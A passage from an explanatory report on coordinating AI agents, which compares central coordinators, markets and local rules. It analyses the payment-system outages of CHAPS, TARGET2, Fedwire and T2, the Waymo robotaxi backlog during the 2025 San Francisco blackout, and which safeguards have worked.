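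The law is also less helpful with AI agents. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that payment rules usually require each payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder. An agent told to buy a book when the price is right may make a payment that nobody specifically ordered. If the agent pays the wrong person, existing rules don't settle whether the owner, the payment company or the developer should bear the loss.

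It can even be unclear whether an agent has met its obligation. A bank's debt ends when the money arrives, but if one agent hires another to review code, the two may disagree about whether the review was good enough. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, argue that agent commerce has no neutral way to decide such disputes. They propose one, but a coordinator that had to judge the quality of every delivery would be much slower than one that adds up payments.

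The IMF note proposes dividing the process into three layers. In the first, agents interpret what their owners want and propose payments. In the second, fixed rules check each proposal against the owner's mandate and the law. In the third, an ordinary payment system settles the payment. *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (2026) recommends a similar division for netting invoices, with agents negotiating and fixed rules making the commitments, though it doesn't implement such a system.

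This prevents an agent from making a payment its owner didn't permit, but it doesn't prevent gridlock. Permitted payments can still arrive together, or all wait for one another. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents using similar models might time their payments similarly, which would increase the need for liquidity during the day and could delay settlement. They present this as a risk to watch, since few agents make payments yet. The experiments with roads and servers suggest the concern is reasonable.

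### Markets, conventions and bargaining

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that, with very large populations of agents, collecting and weighing everyone's preferences can easily exceed any single coordinator's capacity. They suggest markets instead. Each user could get the same budget of a special currency, and their agents would bid for computing power or an earlier place in the queue. Agents could also bargain. If two of them want the same hotel room, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more.

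The internet is a good precedent for coordination without a center. Computers share its lines by all following the same rule, which is to speed up gradually while messages get through and slow down sharply when they don't. HiveMind borrows this rule for its cap, which rises by half a request at a time while responses are quick and halves after an error. For example, one error cuts a cap of 10 to 5, and it takes ten increases to return to 10.

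The convention of slowing down works on the internet because a sender that does so relieves everyone else. Among agents that pay each other, it would make a shortage of funds worse, as caution did in Afonso and Shin's simulation.

Central planning can also fail in ways that local decisions avoid. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that planned for themselves and occasionally coordinated as a team generally did better than robots under a central planner. In one case, the planner's estimate of progress was wrong, and every robot stood idle. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that when a central planner fixes assignments in advance, one slow agent can hold up the whole team.

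Markets also have weaknesses, several of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. In the flash crash of 2010, automated traders helped drive American share prices down within minutes. More capable agents also negotiate better deals, so agents with equal budgets may get unequal results. Bargaining also takes effort that agents don't always make. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing task, many agents never acted.

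An auction also needs somebody to issue the currency, keep the accounts and stop one owner from posing as many. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and say markets can be combined with central oversight. They propose automated monitors that can temporarily freeze an agent or a transaction, with people deciding only the hardest cases. So the disagreement is mostly about which decisions to centralize.

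Experiments haven't found one design that works best for every task. In an industrial scheduling test, *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026) found that how agents were organized usually mattered more than which model they used. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much a central planner left to other agents, and no setting was best in every field. Cursor's planners also left workers to resolve conflicts between their own changes, and Lin concludes that "the right amount of structure is somewhere in the middle".

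The evidence for central control is strongest where the shared resource is easy to count and a program can enforce the limit. It is weaker for decisions that depend on what each agent has learned while working. The choice may also depend on who can coordinate the agents. A company can appoint a leader for its own agents, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems which arise on their own may not have one. When agents with different owners use the same server, its operator can cap their requests but can't make them accept a common plan.

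## What happens when the coordinator itself fails?

A central coordinator can prevent jams only while it is running. When one bank's computers fail, the other banks can still pay one another, but an outage at the central settlement system stops every bank from using it. Settlement systems in Britain, the euro area and the United States have had outages that lasted hours.

| System and date | Immediate cause | Time without normal service | How service resumed |
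|---|---|---|---|
| CHAPS, October 20, 2014 | Software defects that surfaced after the removal of a member | About 9 hours | Repair, then a restart without the offsetting queue |
| TARGET2, October 23, 2020 | Software defect in a network device | Almost 11 hours | Move to computers in another region |
| Fedwire, February 24, 2021 | Maintenance process that started by mistake during the day | 2.5 to 4 hours | Restored the same afternoon |
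| T2, February 27, 2025 | Faulty hardware | About 8 hours | Move to a backup once engineers had found the fault |

TARGET2 was T2's predecessor. None of these outages resulted from an attack, and three began with a change to, or maintenance on, a working system.

### Routine changes

The Federal Reserve blamed its 2021 outage on human error after an automated data center process started during business hours, Banking Dive (2021) reported. The outage disrupted all 14 of the Federal Reserve's services. Staff noticed the problem at 11:15 a.m. The Associated Press (2021) reported that Fedwire was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 p.m. The Federal Reserve warned that the outage would affect payment deadlines, but it was unclear at the time how many banks or companies had been affected, according to Electronic Payments International.

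Even a small improvement can slow a whole system down. In November 2025, engineers changed the format of a log in T2 to make it easier to read. The new version used so much processing capacity that T2 ran slowly for almost five hours, according to *Operational matters*, a presentation by a European Central Bank (ECB) official (Körner, 2026). A software update also caused short outages on June 29 and July 6, 2026. Euronext reported that the second lasted about 40 minutes.

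Long outages are rare enough that they barely affect availability, the usual measure of reliability. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* gives T2's availability as 99.8%, above its target of 99.7%. The other 0.2% of a year's operating hours is about eight hours, so a system can meet its target and still be down for most of a working day.

### Did the queue bring down CHAPS?

The software behind CHAPS was available 100% of the time from 2008 to 2013, according to the Bank of England. The Bank added the queue that offsets payments in April 2013 and a backup system called MIRS in early 2014. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) found that the code changes for these two additions had introduced all three defects behind the outage.

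The trouble began when the Bank transferred a CHAPS membership from one bank to its subsidiary over a weekend. This meant deleting a member, which the Bank hadn't done since 2008. That spring, while preparing for the transfer, programmers had introduced a defect into the process that maintained members' payment profiles. To test the change, every bank exchanged £1 with the new member, but existing members didn't pay each other. At 6:02 on Monday morning, one existing member tried to pay another, which triggered that defect and then two more.

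One of these caused the system to resume settling urgent payments. Staff didn't know why this was happening or how many payments had gone through, so they decided to check every account before restarting. They had no scripts for this, so they wrote them that morning. The checks took 165 minutes instead of the expected 60 to 90.

The queue contributed to the failure by making the software more complex. The accounts turned out to be correct, so it hadn't settled the wrong payments. Deloitte found that functional errors became much more frequent from 2013, when the Bank introduced the queue, and that the Bank's testing had not kept up. The backup, which was meant to protect against outages, also contributed to this one by making the system more complex.

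To restart CHAPS, staff turned the queue off and settled payments one at a time. They reactivated the banks' accounts in a set order over 25 minutes, and by 3:15 p.m. every bank could submit payments again. The Bank kept the system open until 8 p.m. instead of 4:20 p.m. By then it had settled all 142,759 payments submitted that day, worth £289.3 billion, which is about normal for a Monday.

Same-day settlement was still too late for some customers, because house purchases in England usually complete by 1 p.m. In a Law Society survey with 157 responses, 30% of the affected purchases did not complete until the next day or later. The Land Registry recorded 1,589 home sales that Monday, compared with a typical 2,340, although banks reported that the housing market was fairly quiet.

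### Why the backups didn't take over

The Bank never switched to MIRS. Starting it could take two and a half hours, it had no offsetting queue, and it ran from one data center instead of two. Staff also worried that they could not safely switch back before the weekend. Above all, they kept expecting to finish the repair soon. When a deputy governor asked about MIRS shortly after 8:30 a.m., staff replied that the main system should be running by about 11:30, which was roughly when MIRS could be ready. The repair took almost four hours longer. Deloitte agreed with the decision to repair the system, given the limits of MIRS, but concluded that an early switch could have reduced the harm to the public.

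TARGET2 was designed with better backups, with two sites in each of two regions and a separate system for critical payments. On the Friday of the outage, engineers preparing for weekend work changed a setting on TARGET2's network devices. The change worked on six of the eight devices but triggered a software defect on the other two, according to BTW Media, which summarizes the official reviews. Both sites in the active region relied on the same network, so the nearby backup did not help. The system for critical payments was also unavailable.

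Crisis managers took almost six hours to decide to move TARGET2 to the other region. The move took another two hours, and normal payment processing didn't fully resume until about 1:20 a.m. The ECB closed Friday's business at 3:30 on Saturday morning, after the system had processed all pending instructions. But TARGET2 had rejected more than 900 payments worth about €12 billion, and some banks couldn't resend theirs because their own systems had closed. The disruption would have been worse if about 85% of the day's value hadn't settled before the failure.

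A nearby backup had worked much better in August 2020, when work on power supplies brought TARGET2 down. The second site in the region took over about three and a half hours later. The switch itself took only about an hour, though some connections took longer to return. A backup in another building can protect against a local power failure, but not against a fault in a network that both buildings use.

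Even a small share of common faults makes two sites much more likely to fail on the same day. Suppose each site fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If one failure in ten hits both sites, they fail together about once in 1,000 days.

The T2 outage of 2025 showed another weakness of backup copies. T2 became unavailable at 10:15 a.m., after the related system for securities trades had already gone down, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Engineers first suspected the database and didn't switch to a backup, because a database fault would also have affected a backup with the same data. In the afternoon they found the real cause, a faulty piece of hardware, and moved to a backup, TechSpot reported. Settlement resumed by 6 p.m. The hardware had several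 backups of its own, but they had failed to take over, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

During the outage, banks kept adding payments to the queue, and an emergency channel stayed open for "very critical payments", according to Metrobank Wealth Insights' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. The ECB closed the business day at midnight instead of in the evening. Thousands of people received their salaries or welfare payments late.

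Engineers may need to find the cause of a failure before they can safely switch to an identical copy of the system. If the backup uses different software and has its own reliable record of the balances, they can switch before finding the cause.

### Smaller buffers

Banks that rely on a central queue can hold less money, but if the queue fails, they need that money again. When the Bank of England restarted CHAPS without its queue, banks could no longer count on a saving that the Bank had put at about £4 billion a day. The Bank asked them to raise their limits on what they would send one another. This caused no problems, partly because British banks held plenty of money at the time.

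A system with less slack would have more trouble. CHIPS, the private American payment system, needs almost $350 billion less liquidity than ordinary RTGS would, by its operator's estimates. If CHIPS lost its netting algorithm and had to settle every payment individually, banks might have to find that much more money the same day. American banks could probably do so now, because they hold about $3 trillion at the Federal Reserve, but they could not have done so with the $15 billion they held in 2001.

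Banks could keep the extra money as a precaution, but they would then lose the saving the queue was meant to provide. They could instead rely on the central bank to lend in an emergency, but the queue's savings would then depend partly on a lender that AI agents may not have.

In one respect, a complete outage can do less damage than the failure of a single large bank. In September 2001, the affected banks kept receiving money they couldn't pass on, which drained the other banks' balances. When the whole system stops, no money moves, and each bank can resume with the balance it had before. According to BTW Media, only 11 banks borrowed from the ECB's overnight lending facility after the TARGET2 outage, for a total of €19 million. Bank of New York alone had needed to borrow $22.6 billion in 1985.

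### Driverless taxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

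*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's account doesn't mention the network outage, so it's unclear how many cars were waiting their turn for an answer from remote staff and how many had lost contact with them.

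A check that delays one car by a few seconds can stop much of a fleet when every car needs it at the same time. Suppose 800 cars share remote staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per ten hours of driving, or about 1.3 requests a minute across the fleet, so the staff are idle most of the time.

In a blackout, each car might send a request after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 were moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. Cars would pile up in the queue until only 400 were driving and sending 20 requests a minute, the most the staff can answer. The other 400 would be stopped, each waiting about 20 minutes for an answer. Stopped cars also block traffic, including other Waymo cars that need no help.

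These numbers are invented, since Waymo did not publish how many requests it received or how long the cars waited. But they illustrate why a check can pass years of tests and still fail in a blackout. Cars are normally uncertain for largely unrelated reasons, but a blackout makes many of them uncertain for the same reason. Waymo says that it introduced the checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

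As the blackout went on, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Three days later, it announced a software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also began refining the confirmation rules to suit its larger fleet.

In the example, the backlog would disappear if each car sent fewer than one request per 40 minutes of driving. Doubling the staff would only just keep up with 800 moving cars, and would not help a car without a connection. But fewer requests mean fewer human checks when the streets are especially unpredictable. When Waymo announced the update, it had not yet been tested in another blackout of that size.

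### Which safeguards have worked?

Extending the operating day has the best record. It allowed CHAPS in 2014 and TARGET2 in 2020 to finish the day's queued payments before closing. This works only if a system can process payments much faster than they normally arrive. Bank of England staff estimated that their system could settle a full day's payments in less than three hours. In the 2014 outage, 99% had settled by 6 p.m., less than three hours after the restart.

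The participants also have to stay open. After the 2025 outage, the ECB asked banks and other users how late they could keep their own systems running without significant effort. *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) reports that more than half of the 107 respondents could continue until at least 10 p.m., but only about a third could continue past midnight.

Manual fallbacks have worked for small numbers of payments. On the morning of the CHAPS outage, banks faxed their remaining payments for CLS, a system that settles currency trades. They finished by 9:51, too late for the normal closing times in South Korea and Australia. After the restart, CLS received 22 duplicates, and staff needed about two hours to reconcile CLS's account. The Federal Reserve's offline service lets banks submit a few critical payments by hand, but it is meant for a bank that has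 lost its own connection to Fedwire.

Automatic recovery has a mixed record. TIPS, the euro area's instant payment system, had six minor interruptions in 2025 and recovered from each within three minutes. But an automatic restart failed in TARGET2 in March 2020, and the unexpected automatic restart in 2014 made the fault harder to understand.

There is good reason to build a backup differently from the main system, but less evidence of how well this works. MIRS was built this way, and the Bank of England didn't dare use it. The ECB's separate system for critical payments failed to open in 2020 but worked in 2025. The ECB scheduled a six-hour live trial for March 11, 2026, with real payments and compulsory participation for the most important banks. Such trials matter because a backup that nobody has used under real conditions may not work, or staff may not trust it enough to switch.

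Staff also need to know when to stop repairing and switch to the separate system. In 2014 and 2020, they spent hours on repairs that they expected to finish soon or that turned out to be impossible. The ECB now plans to set a deadline by counting back from 10 p.m. For example, if the critical payments would take four hours on that system, staff would have to start preparing to use it by 6 p.m.

Limiting requests can prevent a second jam when service returns. In 2014, so many banks logged in at once to change their settings that some had trouble getting through. The Bank of England had brought accounts back in stages, as Waymo later did with its cars, but the organization that ran CHAPS thought the staged restart might have delayed some customers' payments. Neither case shows what would have happened without the limits, so the best evidence for them is still HiveMind's simulation of coding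 agents, in which capping and resending requests together prevented most failures.

Local default rules can let agents keep working without a coordinator. The four-way stop is one such rule, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often follow it, though Waymo doesn't say how many crossings needed confirmation. A default rule also has to cover what an agent does when its request for confirmation gets no answer. A bank can usually leave a payment in the queue, but a car that waits in the road blocks everyone behind it. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, but a car without a connection could not have received that instruction. It would have needed the rule on board before the lights went out.
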